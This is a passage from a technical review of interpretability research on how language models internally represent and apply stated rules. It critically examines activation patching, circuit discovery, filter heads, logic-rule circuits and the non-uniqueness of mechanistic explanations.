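The mapping had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search can also find patterns that arise by chance. In a model with random weights, which couldn't do the task, it found directions with an IIA of up to 0.69, but those directions scored 0 in every test on changed prompts. Alpaca's directions scored much higher on changed prompts. Directions found with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 reached 0.95 with the limits $2.51 and $5.51. When the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the score was 0.83, close to the model's accuracy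 of 0.84 on those prompts, so the directions didn't just encode the word "yes".

The study suggests that Alpaca compares the price with each limit separately. But these comparisons are results of applying the rule to a price. Of the four hypotheses, the one closest to a representation of the rule itself is the pair of limits, and it did poorly, possibly because the researchers searched almost entirely at the price and the tokens after it. Alpaca could keep the limits at their own positions in the instruction and retrieve them when it makes the comparison, in which case no swap at the price would have exchanged them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model represents the rule before it reads the price.

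### Carrying a stated criterion to a new list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the worked swap. Each prompt to a 70-billion-weight Llama model contained a list of things followed by a request to find, for example, the fruit. The donor prompt might be a request for the fruit in one list, and the recipient prompt a request for the vehicle in another list that also contains a fruit. The two lists shared no items, and the donor's answer, the recipient's normal answer and the answer predicted after the swap were always different.

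Where an attention head attends depends on a comparison between a vector at the current position, the query, and a vector at each earlier position, the key. The researchers swapped only the queries of selected heads at the end of the prompt, not whole activations. In 86% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in the recipient prompt's list to the other items in that list. The researchers call these heads "filter heads" because they pick out the items that meet a criterion.

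This measure compares only the items in the recipient's list, so it can't detect cases in which the model prefers the donor's own answer. A control largely addresses this limitation. The swap still worked in 80% of cases when the donor's list contained no fruit and so had no answer to carry over.

A second experiment tested the other half of the mechanism by exchanging the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, as well as swapping the queries. In 78% of cases, the model then preferred the unrelated item. The query therefore seems to encode what to look for, while the keys encode what each item is. Researchers can change the two independently, as the variable-binding account requires.

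The model depended heavily on these heads. Of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, it still got 22.5% right when the researchers disabled 79 filter heads, compared with 99.6% when they disabled random heads instead. When they chose the same number of heads for their contribution to function vectors from examples, those heads carried the criterion in 0.2% of cases. At least in this task, the model seems to use different heads for a stated criterion than for a task inferred from examples.

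The filter heads seem to select items by meaning rather than apply rules to lists in general. Heads found using types of object also worked for professions (84%), but less well for nationalities (50%) and hardly at all for rhyming words (4%). The heads also mattered for finding the first or last match, which is particularly relevant to the running example, but the criterion transferred poorly between these tasks and the others. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the query mixes the criterion with the task. If so, the model may have no separate part for "fruit" that researchers could move into "find the first vehicle" to get "find the first fruit".

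All these results come from prompts that put the list before the request. When the request came first, the swap almost never worked. The researchers suspected that in this case the model checks each item as it reads and marks the ones that match. To test this, they combined activations from several runs over the same list so that the only marked item met neither the donor's criterion nor the recipient's. When they swapped the state at the end of the prompt in the early or middle layers, the model chose the marked item.

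In the worked example, the rule also comes before the list, so its effect may already be in the activations of the words. A swap at the final token might then leave the answer at "kite" even though the model had used the rule. A swap at the end of the instruction could still change the answer if the model takes the rule from there when it marks the words.

The model can mark "stone" as the first word as soon as it reads that word, but unless the prompt gives the length of the list, it can't mark "kite" as the last word until something shows that the list has ended. It might therefore follow the first-word rule by marking and the last-word rule by searching at the end. If so, a swap between the rules could fail even though the model represents both. The rules "answer with the first word" and "answer with the second word" would make a fairer pair, because the model can mark either word while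 reading the list.

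## Tracing the path from a stated rule to the answer

A successful swap shows that a state carries part of a rule, but not how the information reached that state or which components act on it afterwards. Researchers investigate these questions by looking for the circuit that connects the words of the instruction to the answer.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

The search usually begins with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as saying "first" instead of "last". The researcher patches each component's output from one run into the other, ranks the components by how much this changes the answer, and keeps the top ones as a candidate circuit. In a large model, gradients give a faster but rougher ranking.

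A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour without help from the rest of the model. To test this on a first-word prompt, the researcher lets the circuit's components work normally and replaces the output of every other component with its output from the last-word run. If Δ is the model's score for "lamp" minus its score for "coat", then

faithfulness = Δ(circuit) / Δ(whole model).

A value near 1 means the circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's preference for "lamp". The test doesn't detect components that do the same thing under both rules, because the replacement doesn't affect them. A faithful circuit could therefore omit a head that marks where the list begins, even if the model couldn't follow either rule without it.

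A faithful circuit can also leave out components that duplicate the work of its own. Suppose two heads each fetch "lamp" and either one is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful, but disabling that head would make the circuit fail, while the whole model would still answer "lamp" by using the other. A circuit is complete if this never happens, so that for every set K of its components,

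Δ(circuit without K) ≈ Δ(whole model without K).

A circuit of 13 heads has 2^13 = 8,192 subsets of heads, and larger circuits have far more, so researchers normally test only some of them. In addition, more than one circuit can pass these tests for the same behaviour.

### Thirteen heads that look up a rule

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) searches for the circuit that models use to apply rules in a logic problem. A typical prompt gives two rules, "A or B implies C. D implies E", followed by three facts (A is true, B is false, D is true) and a question about the truth value of C. The model has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, so its first word should be "A", or "D" if the question is about E. The prompt states the rules, but the model has to infer what to do with them from four or six solved examples.

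The researchers studied Mistral 7B and the Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion weights. They tested the two smaller models only on rules with "or", and these models wrote correct proofs for about 70% and 83% of the problems, respectively. The largest model got 86% right on a version that also included "and".

To find the circuit, they patched attention heads between questions about C and questions about E. In Gemma 2 9B, 13 heads mattered most, and they formed four groups:

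- Rule-locating heads work at the letter in the question and attend to the rule that ends in that letter. One of them puts over 85% of its attention there.
- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
- Fact-processing heads attend from the end of the prompt to the sentence that gives the relevant fact.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write first.

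Hong and colleagues tested faithfulness by letting selected heads run normally and setting all the others to their values from the prompt with the other question.

| Heads that work normally | Score difference, relative to the whole model |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
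| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

With no heads working normally, the model scores −1, meaning it prefers the wrong answer as strongly as it usually prefers the right one. With only the 13 heads working normally, the score rises 97% of the way from −1 to its usual value of 1. Without the fact-processing heads, the circuit still slightly favours the right answer, so Hong and colleagues exaggerate when they call what remains after removing any group "almost trivial". A completeness test must also remove the same group from the whole model, where backup heads could take over.

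To test what the rule-locating heads do, the researchers replaced these heads' keys with those from a prompt that gave the two rules in the opposite order. The patch moved the model towards the answer for the other rule, as expected if the heads find a rule by its place in the prompt. Patching in a finished answer would have changed nothing, because both prompts have the same correct answer.

This explains how a model uses a stated rule in more detail than patching a whole activation can. It fits the variable-binding account fairly well, because the model looks up a rule and then a value for one of its letters. But a rule-locating head may only have to match the "C" in the question to the "C" in the rule. In the two smaller models, the rest of the circuit never had to distinguish "or" from "and", so it could have worked by finding a true fact about a letter in the same sentence. The largest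 model did have to distinguish them, and it had additional heads that attended to those words. Patching these heads between prompts with different operators strongly affected the answer, which is the best evidence in the study that part of the circuit represents the operation in the rule.

### When the model does the work

Hong and colleagues describe the models as "lazy" because the main circuit becomes active only after the question. Their first search could not have found anything earlier, since the two prompts were identical up to the letter in the question. The experiments that changed the rules or facts are better evidence for this description, because those prompts differed earlier and the same groups of heads still had the largest effects.

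In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used shorter problems, such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". They covered 11 types of logical rule, such as De Morgan's laws, and tested two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompt states how C depends on A and B but doesn't state these laws, so the model must already have learned how "not" and "or" work.

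The researchers replaced the activations of one part of the prompt at a time with average values. Replacing those for the facts mattered most in early layers, those for the expression in middle layers, and those for the final "C is" in late layers. Patching individual tokens gave the same order, with most of the effect at the last token of each part.

The first and last of these stages follow largely from how a transformer works, as they did when Pola and Balasubramanian patched a keyword. The middle stage is more informative. When the facts came first, patching the last token of the expression moved the model towards the correct answer, even though that token comes before "C is". At that token, the model must already have gathered information about the facts, and it may have worked out the value of C.

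That seems to contradict the earlier study's finding that models are lazy, but the prompts may explain the difference. A model given only one expression can start computing before it reads the question, but a model given two unrelated rules can't determine which one it needs until then. A model that follows "answer with the first word" might likewise start computing early or late, depending on the rest of the prompt.

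Chen, Yan and colleagues also disabled heads they had grouped by attention pattern. In Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, disabling 64 heads that attend back to the truth values reduced the probability advantage of the correct answer by 0.74. Disabling 64 random heads outside the groups raised it by 0.04. The groups were much less distinct in Llama, and in Mistral, disabling random heads was also damaging.

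The analysis included only pairs of problems where the model got both right, which left 35 to 40% of the pairs for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, so many of the included pairs may be lucky guesses. The results for Qwen3 are more reliable because it got both right in about 75% of pairs when the facts came first.

### A digest at the end of the instruction

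The logic problems show how a model uses one of several rules in a prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) instead studied instructions that apply to the whole task. They tested the compact-digest account by looking for a summary of the instruction at the instruction's last token, before the model has read the query.

The researchers wrote two pairs of tasks in which the query stays the same and only the instruction differs. In one pair, the model gives either the comparative form or the antonym of an adjective. In the other, it either names an animal's typical colour or says whether the animal can fly. Four further tasks came from BigBench, including one on metaphors and one on sarcasm. The models were OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in base, fine-tuned and DPO versions. According to the current text of the paper, the DPO version started from the fine-tuned one.

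The researchers replaced the instruction with a single filler token and patched in the activation from the last token of the real instruction, at one layer or two layers together. They measured the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The table gives the largest average increase in reciprocal rank from any patch in the 7B models.

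| Task | Base | Fine-tuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative form | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Colour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These increases are small. If the patch had moved the answer from far down the ranking to the top in every prompt, the increase would have been close to 1. The state at the end of the instruction helps with some tasks, but one or two layers of it are a poor substitute for the instruction.

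The researchers also collected 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activation at the last token. The probe was over 98% accurate in both the base and tuned models. The tasks are about such different things that words like "opposite" or "fly" would probably be enough to identify them.

### Whether two patches do more than their sum

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the patches are superadditive, meaning that two layers together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects:

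f(layers i and j) > f(layer i) + f(layer j).

This would matter for every circuit search that ranks components one at a time. A component that has an effect only in combination with another would rank low, and the researcher might discard it.

The statistical evidence for superadditivity doesn't hold up. For the ten best combinations in each task, the researchers recorded a 1 for each prompt where the joint effect was at least as large as the sum, and a 0 otherwise. They then ran a t-test on these numbers. The published t-values match a test of whether the average differs from 50, presumably because they meant 50%. With 100 prompts and an average of p,

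t = (p − 50) / √(p(1 − p)/99).

For p = 0.5 this gives −985.0, one of the reported values. An average of ones and zeros cannot come close to 50, so every combination had to appear highly significant.

The average can be calculated from the t-value and its significance level. One pair the paper highlights is layers 3 and 7 in the 1B models, for the question of whether an animal can fly. Patching both layers had an effect at least as large as the sum of their separate effects in 39 of 100 prompts in the fine-tuned model and in about half in the DPO model. Ties also count in favour of superadditivity. Any pair that includes the last layer produces a tie, because no later layer reads the patch at this token and so it can't affect the answer.

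Some combinations did pass in most prompts, and the average effects may still be superadditive, but the superadditivity could come from using reciprocal rank as the measure. Suppose the correct answer is second, 3 points behind the leader, and each of two patches adds 2 points to its score. Neither patch alone changes its rank, but together they put it first and raise its reciprocal rank from 0.5 to 1. The effects on reciprocal rank therefore look superadditive even though the effects on the score are additive.

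### Following paths without patching

Because they believed that the effects of patches don't add up, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method that leaves the activations alone. For any single prompt, a linear step can stand in for each nonlinear step in the model and give the same result. If an MLP sets negative numbers to zero, for example, then on that prompt

MLP(x) = W₂ D W₁ x,

where W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights and D keeps the numbers that were positive and removes the rest. With the attention weights also fixed, the score for an answer is a sum of contributions from separate paths. Each path starts at one token of the prompt and runs through a series of heads and MLPs to the output.

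A path can take 34 routes through a layer with 16 heads, since it can go through one head or none, and then through the MLP or around it. Over 16 layers, that makes more than 10^24 paths. The researchers therefore followed each head only to the one, two or three positions it attended to most. They kept the paths that, taken alone, would rank the correct answer among the top 100 tokens.

In most of the cases Bigoulaeva and colleagues examined in the 1B models, the last token of the instruction started more of these paths than any other token. For the instruction about flying, which has a second sentence asking for "yes" or "no", the full stop after the first sentence started the most. They take this as a sign that the model summarises an instruction as soon as it is complete. They also found that mostly the same heads were active in the earliest layers across tasks, while the heads active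 in later layers differed by task. They conclude that a common circuit builds the summary, which then selects a circuit for the task.

This conclusion has two problems. First, the similarity scores in the main text compare versions of the method on the same task, not different tasks. Second, in the last two layers, the sets of active heads found by following one position and by following two overlapped by only 0.24 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical sets. A difference between tasks in those layers could therefore partly reflect the choice of method.

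The other problem is that a path from the last token starts with the input vector for a full stop, which is the same for every instruction. When the full stop's position gathers information from the word "antonym", this method assigns that information to a path that starts at "antonym". Counting the paths from the full stop therefore doesn't measure how much the digest contributes.

According to the paper's introduction, it is also only instruction tuning that gives the digest its power to select a circuit. The patching results in the table give little sign of this, since the base model gained about as much as the tuned ones. The raw scores do differ. For the question about flying, patching raised the correct answer's score by up to 4.1 in the fine-tuned 7B model and 5.4 in the DPO model, but only 0.7 in the base model. However, the researchers warn that a patch can raise the scores of all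 tokens at once. Davidson and colleagues found that base models can act on instruction vectors from tuned models, which is another reason to doubt the claim. Patching the base model's digest into the tuned model, and the reverse, would test it directly.

The study provides some evidence for the compact-digest account's claim that a useful digest exists before the query, but it doesn't establish that the digest selects a later pathway. To test that, a researcher could patch the digest for "antonym" into a prompt that asks for the comparative form and check whether both the answer and the active heads change. Even if they did, the result wouldn't show whether the digest has separable parts, because the patch would replace all of it at once.

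### How much the rule's own words contribute

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, start from the rule's words rather than a particular head or token. They mark the span that states the rule in each prompt and pair the prompt with one that has a different rule in the same place. They then examine how much the span contributes to each token of the response. They do the same for spans of evidence to study why models sometimes ignore facts in the prompt.

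Attention makes this possible because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to. The contribution of the rule span at a given layer and position is the part of that sum that comes from the rule's tokens:

B = Σ (attention weight on token s) × (what the head copies from s), over all heads and all s in the rule.

If ΔB is the difference in this contribution between the two prompts, the change in the log-probability of a response token is

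δ = Σ (gradient of the log-probability with respect to B) · ΔB + R,

with the sum taken over the chosen layers and positions. R covers everything else, including effects too large for a gradient to estimate well. The changes for all the tokens add up to the change for the whole response.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues derive two conditions for a rule to influence the response. Its contributions must be large enough, and they must not cancel out. If one layer's contribution raises the log-probability of "lamp" by 0.8 and another's lowers it by 0.7, the rule's words have almost no effect even though the model has processed them. These conditions would hold for any sum, so they aren't new findings about language models, but researchers can check which one failed when a model breaks a rule.

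In one experiment, researchers ran each model with two different rules, took the difference between the activations, and added it to the run with the second rule. This restored the behaviour required by the first rule in 94% of cases for a Qwen model and in all cases for a Mistral and a Llama model. Adding a difference from a mismatched rule restored it in 5 to 31% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses the difference. But adding the whole difference between two runs to one of them is the same as patching, so the result doesn't show how the rule is organised within that difference.

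The paper also reports that rules mainly affect choices about the structure and content of a response, and that strengthening a span's contribution can reverse a wrong choice. The method is therefore promising for studying why a model breaks a rule it has encoded. It is less suited to choosing between the four accounts, because the words "first" and "last" would contribute to the answer under all of them. A researcher who measured the rule's contribution only at the answer would also miss it if the model marked the right word while reading the list, as Sen Sharma and colleagues found for some prompts.

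### From activations to weights

A circuit found by patching activations shows where information passes during a run. A head in the circuit may do something essential with the rule or just pass on what an earlier component computed. *Weight Patching*, the 2026 study that extracted separate vectors for six instructions, investigates where the ability to follow instructions is stored in the weights.

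To patch weights, a researcher copies a component's weights from one version of a model into another with the same architecture. In the running example, this could mean copying one attention head from a tuned model that follows the last-word rule into a base model that doesn't. The prompt and all the other weights stay the same. If the base model then answered "coat", the change that tuning had made to that head would be enough to produce the behaviour, given what the base model could already do.

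A failure would be harder to interpret because tuning changes many components together, and a head from the tuned model may depend on input that only other tuned components provide. A success wouldn't show that the head contains the rule, because the rule is in the prompt. The head could contain a general way of applying rules, or it could just make the base model answer instead of continuing the text. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to test the patched model on rules that weren't used to choose the head.

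## Whether internal evidence picks out one explanation

A look-up table and a procedure can give the same answer to every prompt, so outputs alone can't show which one a model uses. Internal experiments can rule out many such alternatives. But researchers who find a circuit or an algorithm that passes the usual tests rarely check whether a different one would also pass. A language model has far too many possible circuits to check them all, but researchers can list every possible circuit in a very small network.

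### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their first example computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network could build XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way, such as

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

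An explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons act as those gates. This network had only six neurons between its inputs and its output, in two layers of three.

In one search, the researchers started with circuits, running every possible one without the rest of the network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and accepted an interpretation if the neuron's activations were consistent with the gate's values. The circuits had about 536 complete interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

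In another search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They accepted a match only if every interchange intervention gave the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, some for each algorithm. Both algorithms therefore got a perfect score on a test researchers also use to choose between hypotheses about language models.

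Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds up two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both interpretations fit all four possible inputs, but they hardly contradict each other, because the neuron carries the sum, which determines the output of either gate. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be partial descriptions of the same activations. Two locations for one variable can also both be right, for example if one layer passes the variable to the next. Two different algorithms that both pass every swap are harder to reconcile.

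When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These figures exclude networks where the search found nothing. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions. Language models use the same weights for many tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they have fewer explanations for each task.

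They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any circuit for the whole network could continue through any of these, so the network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

These tests were easier to pass than the best tests of a language model would be. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The researchers required the circuits only to work alone, not to be complete. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind. They doubt that preferring simple explanations would be enough, since it did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

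### A mapping that contains the algorithm

In interchange interventions, most researchers allow only linear mappings between activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this limit. They proved that a suitable mapping then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

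- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for all finite texts.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never lead to the same activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
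- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

These assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it rarely fails in practice.

The mapping in the proof is a reversible function φ, which recodes a layer's activations h as new coordinates. In the simplest case, one coordinate holds the algorithm's variable and the other holds everything else:

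φ(h_donor) = (d₁, d₂)

φ(h_recipient) = (r₁, r₂)

The swap puts the donor's first coordinate into the recipient and then reverses the recoding:

h_new = φ⁻¹(d₁, r₂)

Because no two prompts have the same activations, φ can encode the entire prompt in each coordinate. In an ordinary run, both coordinates identify the same prompt. After a swap, d₁ identifies the donor and r₂ the recipient, a pair that never occurs in an ordinary run. Sutter and colleagues can therefore choose which activation φ⁻¹ gives for this pair, and they choose one that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

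In the example swap between the lists "lamp, river, coat" and "stone, apple, kite", the answer "stone" was supposed to indicate a rule and "lamp" a finished answer. With an unrestricted mapping φ, a researcher could get either result from the same layer of the same model. The two code numbers identify both prompts, so the researcher can work out the answer their hypothesis predicts and build φ to assign the pair an activation that produces it. The result would then not show anything about how the model applies the rule.

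Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as mappings and tested them on Pythia, a family of open language models. Given a prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They found mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Random weights contain no learned algorithm, so it must have come from the mapping.

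Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a model stores in a more complicated way, but a perfect score is uninformative if they allow any mapping. The paper offers no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

### Whether restricting the mapping solves the problem

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical object runs a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that naive definitions are trivial because they imply that almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues present Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger argument of this kind. They respond by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and using it to explain behaviour.

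They accept that, without restrictions on the mapping, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, because the mapping would let someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour well only if it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. For that, the algorithm's variables have to correspond to states that the network uses when it handles new cases.

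Their example is a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks each pair separately and compares the results. Another checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without a separate check of the second pair. An observer can still recover the result of the second check, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer have the same value. A permissive mapping therefore counts the second circuit as an implementation of the first circuit's algorithm. But to change the result of the first check without affecting the second, an experimenter would have to replace the function that computes the final answer, not just change a stored value.

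Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes a claim easier to refute. Geiger and colleagues think this restriction is plausible because later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction. They also report that researchers have found causal variables stored non-linearly in small recurrent networks, but not yet in a pretrained large language model. Linearity is therefore a hypothesis about how models store information, and it could be wrong for some rules.

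The reply by Geiger and colleagues explains well why an unrestricted match is uninformative, but it overstates how hard misleading mappings are to learn. They say that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the mappings that the theorem guarantees exist. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on the matching-pairs task, and this was true of only one, for which IIA stayed around 50%. For the other two, the learned mappings were nearly perfect at every layer, so the difficulty of finding a misleading mapping is not a reliable safeguard.

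Testing the mapping on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange intervention accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this failure. Linear mappings need the same check. Wu and colleagues found directions in a model with random weights, and testing on new material showed that they were spurious.

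Sutter and colleagues also tested the mappings at different points in the training of the largest Pythia model they used, which has 410 million weights. The most complex mapping had nearly perfect IIA from the start, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The linear mapping's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This is evidence for the linear mapping, because a good explanation of an ability should not succeed before the model has that ability. But the linear mapping's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the mapping may also have solved part of the task itself.

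A linear direction for "position" would therefore be much more convincing if it also worked with words and wordings of the rule that the researcher had not used to find it. Restricting the mapping rules out explanations in which the mapping, rather than the model, performs the computation, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that make the same predictions.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

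The networks in Méloux and colleagues' study were tiny, so it was unclear whether pretrained language models also have several circuits for one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The correct continuation was the sixth word. The prompts contained no instruction, so the model had to continue a pattern, as with an induced rule.

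The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each combination of the five models and five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time if doing so hardly changes the output. In the largest model, it kept about 2.6% of the 80,581 connections.

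The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that internal states from one band could replace those from another. Comparing only the circuit diagrams could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the model has separate mechanisms for common and rare words. The researchers call this mismatch between the circuits' connections and their function "phantom specialization". They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement.

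Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits. If a model has several connections that can do the same job, a search that removes them one at a time must leave some in place, and small differences between the prompts can affect which ones remain. The resulting circuit is one of many that would have worked.

To support the separate-skills account, researchers would have to show that the circuits for two rules differ more than the circuits from repeated searches with one rule, and that the parts found with one rule are of little use for the other. If the circuits for "answer with the first word" and "answer with the last word" shared only half their connections, the model might have two skills, but two searches with the same rule might also overlap by only half. Similar caution applies to Davidson and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples rely on mostly different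 heads.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The faithfulness test of the 13-head circuit for logic problems also let whole heads work normally, so the circuit's high score is evidence about those heads but not about particular connections between them.

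The study can't exclude every difference between common and rare words. The smallest advantage its transfer test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study also treated each connection as the same at every token position, so it would have missed mechanisms that differed only in the token positions where they operated.

### Two ablations of the same neurons

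Researchers who test the same components can reach different conclusions if they disable them in different ways. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on another prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) compares the two methods on the same neurons.

A demonstration from Goodfire prompted the study. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was still 0.91. This shows that the chosen group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether another group could have had the same effect.

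Yavuz first asked a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose between two cities in ten questions about capitals. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. The effect also appeared on rephrased questions and ten new ones. But replacing the activations of the same 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

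The two results are compatible because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. Their activations typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions. Zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, while resampling replaced it with an almost identical one. The neurons therefore matter for answering the questions, but there is no sign that they carry information about which city is correct.

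The same could happen with a stated rule. If a neuron is equally active for "first" and "last", zeroing it might stop the model from following either rule, even though the neuron contains no information about which rule applies. Resampling its activation between the two rules would reveal this by having no effect. But no patch between the two rules can detect what the neuron contributes to both.

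Yavuz then tested questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz patched 12 selected neurons with their activations from the first-step question alone. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Patching random neurons never did. Patching the selected neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

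A group of 12 neurons has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Patching between one and eight neurons was enough to change the preferred answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

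Simple addition could produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the score difference between the two answers by 0.5. If the model prefers the correct answer by 2 points, any five neurons can reverse its preference, so many pairs of non-overlapping groups can each do so. If it prefers the correct answer by 4 points, nine neurons are needed, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The model would not have two mechanisms in either case. The effects in the experiment were roughly additive, although a group's effect tended to be somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Many of the non-overlapping groups may therefore be different parts of one combined effect.

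This was a small study by a single author, and it changed activations only at the last token, so its findings are more useful as a warning about interpreting ablations than as an estimate of how often language models have alternative mechanisms. Yavuz also cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found structurally different but faithful circuits for the same task in large language models. In one of these circuits, no single connection was indispensable.

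### When a second explanation is a problem

If two circuits can each carry the position from the word "first" to the answer, the model still uses a representation of the position. This redundancy refutes only the claim that a particular pathway is the only one. Whether there is a second pathway matters to someone who wants to stop the model from following a rule, because removing one circuit would leave the other in place.

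A second explanation is a more serious problem if it divides the rule into different parts. For example, swaps between "first" and "last" can't show whether the model looks up a position or chooses between two unrelated routines. The researcher then needs a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as a position or an operation that was not part of the search.

Sometimes there may be no case in which two explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. They point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept several explanations. That is reasonable if the explanations also predict the same results after an intervention or further training. But if only one of them requires the model to have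 separate states for the parts of a rule, accepting them all would not help someone who wants to know whether those states exist.

The number of explanations is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. Thousands of circuits that differ only in interchangeable connections do not weaken a claim about the rule's structure, but a single rival algorithm with different parts is enough to undermine it if that algorithm passes all the same tests.

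### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can test whether a method recognises a real difference by using it on a model whose mechanism they already know. The random models in Sutter and colleagues' study are one simple check of this kind. They contain no learned solution to the task, so a method that finds a solution in them can also find a nonexistent one in a trained model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues made the opposite check. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue in the prompt indicating which one to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. The other was to ignore the earlier text and answer from a fixed list of token pairs memorised in training. Before searching for circuits, the researchers disabled groups of components and confirmed in six models that the two rules depended on different groups.

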